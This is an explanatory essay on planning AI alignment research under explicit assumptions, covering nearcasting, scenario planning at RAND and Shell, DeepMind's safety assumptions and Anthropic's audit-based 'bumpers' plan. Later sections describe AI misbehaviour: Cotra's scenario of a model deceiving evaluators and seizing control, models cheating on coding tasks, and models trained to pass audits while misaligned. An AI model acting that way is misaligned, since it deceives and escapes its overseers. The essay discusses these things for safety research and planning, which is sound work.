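# Planning AI alignment research under explicit assumptions about the future of AI

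## What does it mean to plan alignment research under stated assumptions?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned, and much of the research is motivated by the fear that a very capable misaligned system would do irreversible harm. Alignment researchers have to choose their problems now, without knowing when very capable systems will arrive, how developers will build them or how much time there will be to make them safe. One way to choose is to write down assumptions about how AI will develop, work out what research would be useful if they are true, and then check how much of that research would still be worth doing if they are wrong.

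Several terms recur in such plans. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating scientific research. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability, so a person with "short timelines" expects it within a few years. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, which may be slow or fast. The paradigm is the basic way developers build AI systems. At present, they train large neural networks on data and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the system for good results. These networks are programs whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers rather than rules a programmer wrote. Automated AI R&D means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. This could shorten timelines, speed up takeoff and perhaps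 bring in a new paradigm.

The same project can be vital in one future and useless in another. Suppose a group wants to work out a mathematical theory of how neural networks come to have goals, and expects to need ten years before anyone can apply it to a real system. This may be the best thing the group could do if transformative AI is twenty years away, but if it is three years away, the theory will be less than a third finished when developers need it. A quick test for misbehaviour in today's models would be ready within three years but probably obsolete in twenty, since developers may have changed paradigm by then. The theory could still be worth starting on the three-year timeline if AI systems can do good research themselves by then, because they might use the group's early work to finish it in months.

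Research planned under the wrong assumptions can do harm, which is worse than wasting effort. In *AI Strategy Nearcasting*, Karnofsky describes finding it hard, as a grant-maker, to say what to fund, because many actions that would help under one theory of the future would do harm under another. He contrasts a "caution" frame with a "competition" frame. Under the first, someone who mainly fears that careless developers will build misaligned AI wants everybody to slow down. Under the second, someone who mainly fears that the wrong country or company will get there first wants the right one to hurry. He proposes nearcasting, which means asking what to do if transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's.

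A researcher who declines to speculate and picks work that seems useful on the whole is still relying on a view of the future, and an unwritten view is hard to argue with. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history of planning at the oil company Shell, describes a firm run by consensus whose official view of the future was largely implicit and therefore particularly hard to change. The same can happen in a research field where most people have settled on similar timelines without saying so.

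### The five steps

The method has five steps. The example running through them is invented.

1. State the assumptions. A planner might suppose that developers go on building AI as they do today, that AI systems do most AI research by 2030, and that the leading developer can pause for six months at most before a rival overtakes it. DeWeerd (1967), in *Political-Military Scenarios*, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, told writers of war scenarios to explain whatever differs from the present and to allow "no great unexplained leaps". By that rule, the planner also owes an account of how AI gets from today's role in research to the one it has in 2030.

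2. Derive what would go wrong and what must be achieved. Under these assumptions AI systems produce more research than people can read, and a misaligned system could slip flaws into its successors. Developers therefore need some way of telling sound work from sabotaged work, and they need it before 2030, since six months is too short to invent one on the spot.

3. Derive the research that follows. Here that means scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise work that they cannot fully check themselves, along with experiments in which researchers plant flaws on purpose and see whether the checks find them. The ten-year theory drops off the list unless its authors can say what part of it would be ready in time, or how AI systems would finish it.

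4. Repeat under other assumptions and compare. If people still do most AI research in 2045, or if developers abandon the present paradigm, the theory comes back and some of the oversight work can wait. What the planner looks for is research that appears on several of the lists. Robust decision making, a family of methods for finding choices that do tolerably well across many futures, turns this comparison into a formal procedure.

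5. Watch the evidence and revise. The planner decides beforehand which observations would show that an assumption is failing, and what to change if they appear. Assumption-based planning, which RAND researchers developed for the US Army, centres on this step.

Someone who goes through all five ends up with a playbook. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, uses this word for a rule that matches each set of observations about the world with a plan to follow. For example, a playbook could contain one plan to follow if AI systems are writing most of the code at the leading laboratories next year, and another if they are not.

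Most research aimed at one possible world keeps part of its value in others. The experiments with planted flaws, for example, would teach people something about reviewing code even in a world where humans wrote all of it. The fourth step makes it easy to assume that research is useful only if the world it is aimed at comes about, which Stein-Perlman himself calls a somewhat crude simplification. The comparison should instead estimate how much a project would be worth under each set of assumptions, because a yes or no for each will mislead.

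The second and third steps are easy to skip, because a set of contrasting futures already looks finished. Wack (1985), who directed scenario work at Shell in the 1970s, describes in *Scenarios* an early attempt at the company's French branch. His team took two open questions, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, and combined the answers into four futures. The exercise produced only obvious and conflicting strategies. A later, more careful set for Shell's top managers covered a wide range of internally consistent futures, but the managers could still not base a decision on it. Asking whether timelines are short or long and whether takeoff is slow or fast likewise gives four futures, and nothing about research follows from them until someone works out what would go wrong in each.

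### Forecast, scenario, threat model and recommendation

"AI systems do most AI research by 2030" could be a prediction, an assumption, a danger or a goal, and readers of plans often mistake one for another. The table compares the four kinds of statement, again with invented examples.

| | Question it answers | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | What will happen? | AI systems will probably do most AI research by 2030. | 2030 passes and people still do most of it. |
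| Scenario | What are we supposing? | Suppose that AI systems do most AI research by 2030. | The story contradicts itself, or nobody can explain how the world would get there. |
| Threat model | How would harm come about? | An AI system doing research plants a flaw in its successor, and no reviewer finds it. | Some link in the chain could not happen, or reviewers would reliably catch it. |
| Recommendation | What should happen? | Developers should pay now for research on checking AI-written work. | Another use of the money would do more good. |

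A scenario is a consistent set of assumptions about how things will develop, which the planner reasons from but need not believe. The wider planning literature uses the word in roughly this way. For *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) collected 405 passages that state what a scenario is, kept 77 as real definitions and counted the words in them. "Future" was by far the most common, "possible" and "plausible" were both in the top four, and no word for probability was in the top 26. They conclude that scenarios are stories about possible futures, are shaped by forces outside the planner's control, and come in sets whose members differ meaningfully. However, their sample leans towards a tradition that grew up around Shell and avoided probabilities on principle. Wilkinson and Kupers note that American planners came to attach likelihoods to their scenarios and French planners concentrated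 on what should happen, while Shell's planners asked only that a scenario be plausible.

The most common mistake is to treat a scenario as a forecast. When Shell's planners offered three scenarios, managers were tempted to take the middle one as a best guess, and from 1989 the planners usually offered two. *The Use of Scenarios*, a text from Herman Kahn's Hudson Institute, responds to the charge that scenarios lose touch with reality by insisting that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device". This is a sound defence of thinking through strange cases, but a weaker defence of acting on the results. A laboratory that spends three years on research that is useful only if AI systems take over AI research by 2030 is betting on that date, whatever its documents call the assumption.

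Scenarios can also act as recommendations. DeWeerd lists making a particular weapons system look good among the purposes for which defence analysts wrote scenarios, and calls it dangerous and objectionable. A researcher can do the equivalent in good faith by assuming a future in which their own speciality matters most, then correctly concluding that it matters most in that future. The obvious check is to change the assumptions and repeat the derivation.

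Scenarios and threat models can vary independently, which helps to tell them apart. One scenario can contain several threat models. Sabotage by an AI system doing research and theft of that system by a criminal group could both happen in the same 2030 scenario, and they call for different work. One threat model can also fit several scenarios. The sabotage threat model needs only AI systems that do research and reviewers who cannot keep up, so it could apply in 2045 too. Stein-Perlman describes the purpose of threat modelling as understanding a risk deeply enough to act on it. A good causal account shows where somebody could intervene and what it would take to counter the threat. It does not establish how likely the harm is, which is a forecast, or whether preventing it is worth the money, which is a recommendation.

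### From RAND to Shell

Scenarios of this kind began as a tool for thinking about nuclear war. Kahn joined RAND in 1947. According to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, RAND was then the research arm of the US Air Force and had to prepare for a kind of war that nobody had ever fought. Experience was of little use, so Kahn made up stories of how such a war might start and unfold. In one account that Spaniol and Rowland pass on, the writer Leo Rosten suggested the name "scenario", the film studios' old word for a screenplay, and Kahn liked it because it stressed the story over the forecast. The Hudson Institute's text lists three uses for scenarios. They widen the range of possibilities that people consider, force analysts to deal with details they could avoid in the abstract, and serve as artificial case histories where real ones are scarce. DeWeerd adds that RAND also used them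 as background for defence policy and contingency plans and as openings for war games. He recalls a game with no scenario, in which the player for Britain answered a Soviet threat by moving the British army to Colorado. He also tells of an American officer, Matthew Ridgway, who in 1940 wrote a war game that opened with a surprise Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. His colleagues thought the attack too improbable for an exercise, and it happened a year later. DeWeerd chose an example that came true, though, and improbable scenarios that didn't come true produced no such anecdotes.

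Wack knew Kahn's work and adapted it for business. Since 1965 Shell had planned with a computer system that looked six years ahead and in effect assumed that current trends would continue. Wack and his colleagues began by separating what was still open from what was already bound to happen, as a flood downstream on the Ganges is bound to follow heavy monsoon rain upstream. They went through the oil-producing countries one by one and saw that Saudi Arabia, for one, would soon earn more than it could usefully spend and would have little reason to pump as much as the world wanted. In 1972 they presented this conclusion beside a business-as-usual scenario and showed that business as usual would take three miracles at once. No more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the message. Wack concluded that scenarios should aim to change how managers saw the world rather than to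 be well-made documents, and that managers should then rebuild their own strategies. The 1973 set therefore treated the disruption as certain and added "phantom" scenarios in which it came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. The oil embargo followed that autumn, about two years before the date in the 1972 scenarios. Most of this story comes from people who worked for Shell, since Wack ran the group and both Wilkinson and Kupers are former employees. But Wilkinson and Kupers also report that in the 1980s top management largely ignored scenarios of global growth and shifting power that they consider plausible and challenging.

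## Which assumptions have to be stated, and what makes one usable?

Every plan rests on more assumptions than anyone could write down. *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar's book on the RAND method of that name, gives the example of a plan to take somebody out to dinner. Most planners would think of the weather, the traffic, the car and whether the guest is free. Fewer would ask whether the guest eats seafood, which could also ruin the evening. Most unstated assumptions are harmless, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow, and the few dangerous ones are easy to miss among them. An alignment planner can find some of the dangerous ones by looking at where existing plans differ.

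### Where alignment plans differ

- Timelines. Short timelines count against slow projects such as the ten-year theory. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, are far apart. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and people checked, report central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and a median of 2047 from a large survey of AI researchers. Some leaders of AI laboratories expect it within one to four years.
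- Paradigm. A new paradigm could make techniques that work through training useless, but research on securing the computers that AI runs on would mostly carry over.
- Speed and continuity of takeoff. A fast takeoff leaves little time to invent a safeguard after a problem appears, so it favours work done in advance. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that at full speed it would take 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). If capabilities also jump, tests on one generation of systems reveal little about the next, and methods that do not depend on trial and error gain value.
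- Leading developers and their lead time. A developer with a year's lead can stop to study a worrying system, but one with a month's lead can use only the safeguards it already has. If several developers are level, a cheap method that all of them would adopt may do more good than a better one that only one of them would pay for.
- Willingness to pay for safety. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, matches plans to levels of political will. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years of safety work, action by the US government one to three years, and a leading company acting alone two to nine months. At a company where only a small team cares, research has to be cheap enough for that team to do with little computing power.
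- Difficulty of alignment. If ordinary training mostly works, the most useful research may be finding the occasional failure. If it mostly fails, new theory is worth more, and so is evidence that would persuade developers to stop.
- AI's share of the research. If AI systems are going to do most alignment research, people should prepare to direct and check it. Otherwise they have to solve the hard problems themselves, and should start now.

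In *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a reader's summary of a rough draft plan, a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months. The planners want it to use most of that lead late, once AI systems are capable enough to take over safety research, because a month of delay would then produce far more research than it would today. If the lead turned out to be much longer, they would have the company pause earlier. The value of a lead therefore depends on how much research AI will do as well as on the lead's length, so a planner needs to state both.

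### The four parts of a usable assumption

Stating an assumption is not enough to make it useful. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might develop beyond human level, assumes that researchers will solve AI safety and alignment to a sufficient degree. The report acknowledges that this is "by no means a given" and explains that the assumption is there to keep its scope clear. That is a reasonable way to limit a report, but no one could plan alignment research from it. The report offers no evidence for the assumption, which leaves alignment researchers with nothing to do, and no observation would lead the authors to withdraw it.

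A planner can use an assumption that has four parts: a claim, the evidence for it, what follows for research, and what would refute it. Suppose the claim is that people will still do most AI research in 2035. The evidence might be the later dates in surveys of AI researchers, and what follows is that a ten-year theoretical project is worth starting. For the fourth part, the planner could use two observations that Sarma and colleagues say should make people revise scenarios with long timelines: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first would weaken the claim and the second would refute it, but either would be a reason to reconsider the project before 2035.

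The fourth part is the easiest for planners to leave out, because having evidence for a claim feels like having tested it. But a claim can have plenty of evidence and still be so vague that nothing would count against it.

### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

The fullest published example is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how Google DeepMind means to prevent severe harm from misuse and misalignment. It concerns AI systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Before describing any safeguards, the paper states five assumptions about how such systems will come about, with evidence and a research implication for each. It gives the fourth part, what would refute the assumption, in full for only one of the five, so the reader has to work it out for most of the others.

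**Continuation of the current paradigm.** Shah and colleagues expect AI developers to keep using learning and search to turn growing amounts of computing power and data into capability, with algorithms that use both more efficiently. They say this could be wrong if progress slows to a crawl before AI becomes dangerous, or if a new paradigm replaces the present one.

They cite growth in the inputs as evidence against a slowdown. The computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. One analysis they rely on found that limits on electricity, chips and data, and delays inside large networks, need not prevent a training run in 2030 with 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They also argue against the current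 paradigm being replaced, because investors and researchers have already committed money, equipment and skills to it, continued progress gives investors little reason to look elsewhere, and no mature rival exists. They concede that rising costs could push investors towards cheaper alternatives. The evidence reaches only to 2030, so it supports a plan for the next few years much better than one for the next few decades.

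If AI systems learn from a signal that marks their actions as good or bad, someone has to supply a correct signal even for actions that people cannot judge. DeepMind's plan therefore focuses on amplified oversight, its term for scalable oversight. For example, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. Producing that signal takes a lot of resources, and it covers only the situations that come up in training. The plan therefore adds robust training, which seeks out inputs on which the model fails, and monitoring, in which a system that takes little compute screens outputs and sends the suspicious ones for closer inspection.

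**No human ceiling** is the assumption that AI will not stop improving when it matches the best people. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024 against a human record of 2882, which implies that it would score about 99% against the strongest player in history. AI systems also surpass people at Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins, and they are becoming more general. Shah and colleagues looked for a principled argument that progress must stop at human level and found none, though they call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal". Games have clear rules and an exact score, so they are weak evidence about tasks such as managing a company or choosing a research topic, and the argument depends mostly on the trend towards generality. If the assumption holds, people will eventually need AI's help to supervise AI, and AI systems will have to do most of the thinking in safety research.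 People would then need efficient ways to check the results.

Forecasts of AI timelines disagree, which is evidence that the timelines are uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who produced one of the most detailed forecasts of transformative AI, moved her median from 2052 to 2040 in two years. A study of 95 predictions about AI found that experts contradicted each other and that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of amateurs. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize, expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

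Shah and colleagues conclude from this that the plan should consist mainly of "anytime" mitigations, which developers can quickly add to the way they already build AI. A monitoring system that a developer could install next month offers some protection whenever powerful AI arrives, even if a theory that takes years to finish would offer more.

Uncertainty alone would not justify leaving the theory out, however, because someone who gives 2030 and 2050 equal weight has a reason to fund both kinds of research. The plan leaves it out because powerful AI might arrive soon and DeepMind might be the company that builds it. Shah and colleagues accept as much when they recommend separate investment in slower work, such as the mathematical theory of agents and the science of how neural networks learn. A claim that something is uncertain is also hard to refute, but strong evidence that powerful AI cannot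 arrive soon would change this part of the plan.

**Accelerating improvement.** Automated AI R&D could become a loop in which each better system does research faster than the last. Shah and colleagues claim only that this is plausible. Economists disagree about when explosive growth might happen. William Nordhaus puts it a century or more away, whereas Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give it even odds by 2100.

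Shah and colleagues also use a simple model. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the effort that goes into improving it. The model gives the growth rate of A as

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here λ is how well extra effort pays off, β is how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones, and θ is a constant. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers c, then I = c · A, because more efficient software gives more research from the same machines. Substituting this gives

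dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β + 1)

When the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, the exponent is also above 1, so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before and progress keeps accelerating. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows.

Erdil and his co-authors estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess, the field with the best data. The standard error was 0.15, so the data do not exclude a value of 1. Their median estimates for other fields were above 1, but not statistically significantly so. The model overstates growth by ignoring the computing power that experiments need, and understates it by holding the stock of computers fixed. These estimates do not show that a runaway will happen, but the claim is only that it might. Better estimates from AI research itself would undermine that claim if they put r well below 1. A runaway could leave people very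 little calendar time to notice a new problem and respond, so AI systems would have to speed up safety research too.

**Approximate continuity** is the assumption that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort. Shah and colleagues deliberately don't assume smooth progress over calendar time. If AI accelerates its own development, several years of progress could happen in a few months, so assuming steady progress per year would contradict the assumption of acceleration. Progress could still be smooth relative to inputs, since AI systems would have done several years' worth of research in those months. A developer can rely on this smoothness if it tests its systems after each increase in inputs, however quickly the increases come, and if its safety work speeds up as well.

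The assumption allows some surprising jumps in capability, as long as no system goes in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. The jumps must also be rare enough to deal with using reasonable effort, and narrow enough that other weaknesses still limit what the system can do. A jump that broke these limits would refute the assumption, which makes it the easiest of the five to test after the first.

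The evidence is mixed but mostly supports the assumption that AI will improve without large jumps. Such jumps are rare in the history of technologies that many people were trying to improve. Researchers have predicted scores on broad tests of AI by extrapolating from smaller systems, although in one study the error reached 20 percentage points for a tenfold increase in computation. On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90% in one step, and the two they describe both involved roughly ten times more training computation, or more. They also point out that the assumption could fail if outsiders discovered a new way of using a released model, which would give every user capabilities that nobody had tested for safety.

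Developers can therefore test their safeguards on each generation of AI systems and correct mistakes before the next. They can also postpone work on the most distant risks, such as superintelligence or systems that edit their own weights, because they expect to see them coming.

### The premises of Anthropic's bumpers plan

DeepMind's assumptions are all about how AI will develop, whereas those in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* are about how hard alignment is. The 2025 essay appeared on Anthropic's alignment blog, and its author describes the opinions as personal. Its plan is named after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model with existing methods and audit it repeatedly with many different techniques. When an audit finds a sign of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. They keep monitoring the model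 after release.

The author gives three reasons for making this a priority:

- Alignment is not clearly trivial. Experiments have shown that standard training, used in certain ways, can produce models that try to subvert human control. Partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, and Anthropic only partly fixed the problem.
- Alignment is probably tractable with present methods. Companies had released AI systems widely without discovering deep conflicts with what their developers intended, and the author expects systems able to do research on their own to differ from these in degree more than in kind.
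- Theory will not mature in time. A thorough understanding of alignment could easily take many years, and competition makes it unlikely that developers will wait.

The last claim has the least evidence behind it, and other researchers reject it. *The Plan* proposes starting with basic confusions about what agents are, and gives this theoretical work a better than even chance of succeeding in time. Its median estimate was that powerful AI was only 10 to 15 years away, and it says timelines would matter little until they shrank to about 18 to 24 months. So the disagreement is largely about how soon theory could produce useful results, and two people with the same timelines could still choose opposite kinds of research.

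These three claims rest on a fourth, which the author calls the key hypothesis. It holds that if an early AGI system is misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known technique can probably reveal this in time. One piece of evidence is an auditing trial in which several independent methods exposed facts about a model's alignment that ordinary testing did not easily show, though the conditions were favourable. The author adds that, as of 2025, there were essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This argument is weak, because misalignment that no technique can detect would not show up as a case.

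The author is unusually clear about when the plan's assumptions would stop holding. Systems that reason far better than people may resist current training methods and find ways around audits that no human tester would think of. Repeated audits also select for models that pass them, so a developer who retrains many times with only two or three techniques may end up with a model that is good at passing audits but not aligned. If retraining keeps failing in the same way, developers should change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment seems intractable. These limits make the plan best suited to what Anthropic calls intermediate-difficulty scenarios, in which alignment is neither easy nor out of reach.

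### The negation test

Planners can find the assumptions that matter most by supposing each one false and asking how much of the plan is left. A RAND report on the US Army's plans for the early 21st century calls an assumption important if its negation would significantly change the plan. Dewar later renamed such assumptions load-bearing, like a wall that holds up a building. The table applies the test to DeepMind's plan. Shah and colleagues work out the first two rows, and the others follow from their reasoning.

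| Suppose instead that... | What falls | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in the current paradigm stalls | Much of the research loses its relevance | The danger shrinks too, because AI never reaches the level the plan is for |
| A new paradigm replaces the current one | Most methods that work through training, including amplified oversight in its present form | Probably computer security, limits on access and the habit of attacking one's own safeguards |
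| AI stops at the level of the best humans | Part of the case for amplified oversight, since an expert could judge any single output | AI help with monitoring, because AI systems still produce more than people can read |
| Powerful AI is certainly decades away | The restriction to anytime mitigations | The mitigations themselves |
| AI does not accelerate its own development | The need to automate safety research in a hurry | Nearly everything else, with more time to do it |
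| Capabilities jump | Testing step by step, and the decision to postpone distant risks | Only safeguards that work however capable the system is |

The plan depends most on the assumptions that AI will improve without sudden jumps (continuity) and that no new paradigm will change its basic design. These assumptions reduce the dangers a developer prepares for, so a developer who is wrong about either is unprepared. Assuming that AI might arrive soon, accelerate or surpass people adds dangers to prepare for, and a developer who is wrong about one of these has mostly wasted some effort. Acceleration therefore only has to be plausible, but continuity needs much stronger evidence.

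The failure in the first row may also be less harmless than Shah and colleagues suggest. They say their approach would fail relatively gracefully if progress stalled, since the research would be less useful but the danger would also be smaller. But one of their reasons for expecting no new paradigm is that the present one keeps producing results. If it stopped, investors would have a strong reason to look for another, which could lead to the serious failure in the second row.

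A harsher critique, *We need breadth first AI safety plans*, lists eight conditions that the DeepMind plan depends on and argues that the plan fails if any one of them is not met.

The test gives a different kind of result for the bumpers plan. If alignment turned out to be trivial, Anthropic would have paid for audits it did not need. If alignment were intractable with present methods, models would keep failing the audits, so developers would find out. But if detection did not work, the audits would find no problems, and developers would release a misaligned model with more confidence than before. Detection is therefore the premise that most needs testing. The author proposes to have researchers who know all the audits build deliberately misaligned models and try to get them past every one. A model that got through would expose a gap, but if none did, that would be only weak evidence of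 safety, because researchers can build only a few of the many possible misaligned models.

Planners can negate only the assumptions that someone has written down. Dewar recalls telling the head of planning at a manufacturing company in late 2000 that the company's plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The man was taken aback, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. Readers can overlook even a stated assumption. The numbered list in the summary of DeepMind's paper has only four assumptions, and the assumption about the current paradigm appears there as a phrase qualifying one of them.

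The plan also relies on some assumptions that are not among the five. Shah and colleagues expect AI to accelerate safety research at roughly the same rate as capabilities research for the foreseeable future. If it helped capabilities research much more, safety work would fall behind even if progress were continuous. They also admit that one cautious developer may achieve little if a reckless rival races ahead, but they leave rivals and lead times out of scope. The safeguards against misuse depend on dangerous capabilities appearing in large models from a few central developers. If the danger came instead from combining several parts that are each easy to copy, a criminal could rebuild any protected part without its protections.

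## How is a research plan derived from one fixed scenario?

After stating each assumption, a planner holds them all fixed and derives a list of research from the resulting scenario. In AI alignment, this practice draws heavily on work from the summer of 2022, when Ajeya Cotra first reasoned through an imagined future to identify the danger, and her colleague Holden Karnofsky then used the same future to work out how to respond.

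### Nearcasting

In nearcasting, Karnofsky assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. In the simplest version, developers build it soon, with methods like the ones they already use. He took the name from nowcasting, which means estimating how things stand now. An election nowcast, for example, estimates who would win if people voted today, which is easier than predicting the actual result.

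He claims three benefits and calls all of them speculative. First, a nearcast gives planners a starting point, because once they know what they would do if transformative AI arrived in today's world, they can ask how the real future will differ and what that changes. Second, it directs attention to futures in which preparation may matter most. If transformative AI comes soon, there will be little time to work things out and few other people will have prepared, though how much extra attention these futures deserve also depends on how likely they are. Third, people can repeat a nearcast every few years, see how their answers change, and perhaps learn from that. Karnofsky suspects that people learn more this way than by endlessly refining one answer about a world thirty years away.

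One reader objected that the name "nearcasting" borrows credibility from nowcasting, which has a record of success and decent feedback. The reader suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead. Karnofsky had already admitted that repeated nearcasts give poor feedback, so the two disagree mainly about the label. The poor feedback is still a real limit, because an election nowcast can be checked against the result, while planners can compare a nearcast only with later nearcasts. If the conclusions change, the planners may have learned something, or opinion in their field may have shifted.

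Karnofsky's own, more serious reservation is that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that most of the best human knowledge has relied on observation and experiment. He expects nearcasts to be far less trustworthy than good natural science, and to look silly in places with hindsight. He still thinks people do too little of this work. In his view, the evidence that people reason badly about the long run is weaker than commonly believed, and past futurists rarely used practices that forecasters now recommend, such as attaching probabilities to predictions. He adds that many valuable innovations began with someone trying to be reasonable about a neglected question without a proven method. This last reason is weak because much worthless work began the same way.

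His advice about which details to trust is more useful. We can reasonably predict that the average global temperature will rise over the coming decades, but not whether it will rain on a particular day a few weeks from now. He also trusts predictions about what technology will be able to do at a given price more than predictions about which products people will use. By that standard, it is fairly safe to assume that developers will train AI by rewarding good results. The assumption that the leading company will be able to wait a year is shaky, because it depends on what several rival companies do.

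The nearcast that Karnofsky worked through has these premises:

- An imaginary company called Magma leads in AI. Its managers have good reason to believe that they can develop transformative AI within about a year, and they have not already done so without noticing.
- Magma trains its systems by human feedback on diverse tasks. Roughly, people approve or disapprove of what the system does on a very wide range of tasks, and training adjusts the system towards whatever wins approval.
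- Magma can deploy a system 6 to 24 months later than it otherwise would, for the sake of safety, without a competitor deploying a similar and less safe system in the meantime. It may have better funding or staff than its rivals, or they may be about as cautious as it is.
- Little else has changed since 2022. AI has many new commercial uses but has not fully automated research, and annual economic growth is still below 30%, which would be about ten times the present rate. Developers know that their systems perform well but can say little about what goes on inside them.

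Together these premises imply a very fast takeoff, in which the world goes from looking ordinary to being transformed within about a year. Karnofsky thinks reality will probably differ from the scenario in this important respect. He accepts this simplification because one momentous decision about one system is easier to analyse than a long series of small ones, such as whether to release, for the twentieth time in a year, a system slightly more capable and dangerous than the last. He plans to reason about the single decision first and generalise afterwards.

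### Cotra's derivation of the danger

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) argues that misaligned AI is more likely than not to take control from humanity if three assumptions hold. The first is that companies race to train the most powerful systems they can and do not pause before those systems could defeat all of humanity combined. The second is that human feedback on diverse tasks, applied to larger models and harder tasks, eventually produces systems that can advance science on their own. The third is that companies work hard on everyday safety but take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

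She finds the second assumption plausible but does not claim to believe the other two. She makes them because, in her experience, discussions of takeover turn into arguments about how people would respond to warning signs. Assuming that nobody responds well lets her ask what would happen without special precautions, and therefore what precautions would have to prevent.

In her story Magma trains a single model, Alex, in a laboratory where it cannot freely reach the internet. Magma then sets many copies of Alex to work on science and technology. The derivation has five steps:

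1. Magma trains Alex to do well on many difficult tasks and to behave safely, as far as human evaluators can tell.
2. The training makes Alex a competent and creative planner that can pursue long-term goals in unfamiliar situations. Magma wants these abilities, because they make Alex useful.
3. Alex comes to understand its own circumstances, including that it is a machine-learning model, how Magma trains it and how its evaluators think. Cotra calls this situational awareness.
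4. Evaluators make systematic mistakes, so in some cases deceiving them earns more reward than honesty does. Training therefore pushes Alex to look safe at all times and to deceive people where it pays. Cotra calls this playing the training game.
5. Once Magma deploys Alex, the copies change the world faster than people can follow, and human control weakens. Eventually Alex can do better by seizing control of its rewards and surroundings than by pleasing people.

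Cotra treats the first two steps as premises and the other three as their likely consequences. The fifth step does not require Alex to want reward for its own sake, since control would also give it the freedom and resources to pursue any other goal. She adds that if Magma caught Alex trying to seize control and only penalised it, the penalty could teach Alex to be more patient, and researchers would then see fewer warning signs.

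Much of the disagreement is about the fourth step. It is easy to accept that evaluators sometimes reward deception, but the argument also requires that training produce a system that systematically looks for opportunities to be rewarded for it. Karnofsky knows people who think this is unlikely. If they are right, he says, alignment becomes mostly a matter of finding bad behaviour, training it out and testing again. He considers their view unlikely but possible.

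Cotra expected the future to differ from her story, with slower progress, more division of labour between specialised systems, and continuous training with no clear line between the laboratory and the outside world. In 2022 she put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5%, and she thought that the sooner it came, the more closely events would resemble the story. She had also met machine-learning researchers who thought the scenario was much more likely than she did, but that the risk of misalignment was much smaller. An argument conditional on the scenario suits those readers because they already accept the condition.

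It is less convincing for everyone else. She believes that the reasoning carries over to more realistic scenarios, with complications that mostly leave the conclusion unchanged. But she expected developers to have years of experience with weaker systems in real use, and they might discover and correct the evaluators' mistakes before these became dangerous. She acknowledges that the story is scarier than the future she mainly expected because it leaves less time to develop safer training or to experiment on earlier systems.

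### Karnofsky's derivation of the response

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, takes Cotra's argument as given and asks what Magma should do. Magma could cause a catastrophe by deploying a misaligned system, which he calls action risk. If it holds back, a less careful company may deploy one, which he calls inaction risk. A safe but useless system would not reduce inaction risk, so Magma needs systems that can help with alignment research, repair security holes that a misaligned AI would exploit, help governments check on one another, and produce convincing evidence of the danger.

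He then asks which properties such systems must have. The most obvious is pursuing what people would want if they fully understood what the system was doing. But nobody knows how to assess this, and people do not know what they would want if they understood much more. Karnofsky therefore adds three properties that might be easier to train. These are honesty, at least in answer to fairly simple questions; corrigibility, meaning that the system lets people alter it or shut it down; and legibility, meaning that people can follow its reasoning. For example, if Magma asks for a solar panel twice as cost-efficient as the best existing one, an illegible system might supply factory instructions that work for reasons nobody understands, while a legible one would explain the engineering well enough for a team to design the panel themselves.

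The research list comes from comparing these properties with the ways in which Cotra's story goes wrong.

| What goes wrong in the story | What Magma needs | Research that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' mistakes reward deception | Accurate rewards | Splitting hard tasks into parts that people can judge, debate between AI systems, and ways to use a system's internal state as well as its answers |
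| The system behaves well in training and differently when it has a real chance to take control | Good behaviour in situations unlike any in training | Searching for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and training against them |
| People leave openings that a misaligned system could use | Fewer openings | Computer security, resistance to manipulation, and limits on how much AI systems may do alone |
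| Penalties teach the system to hide | Reliable evidence about whether alignment is working | Very thorough audits, and experiments on how training choices affect misbehaviour |

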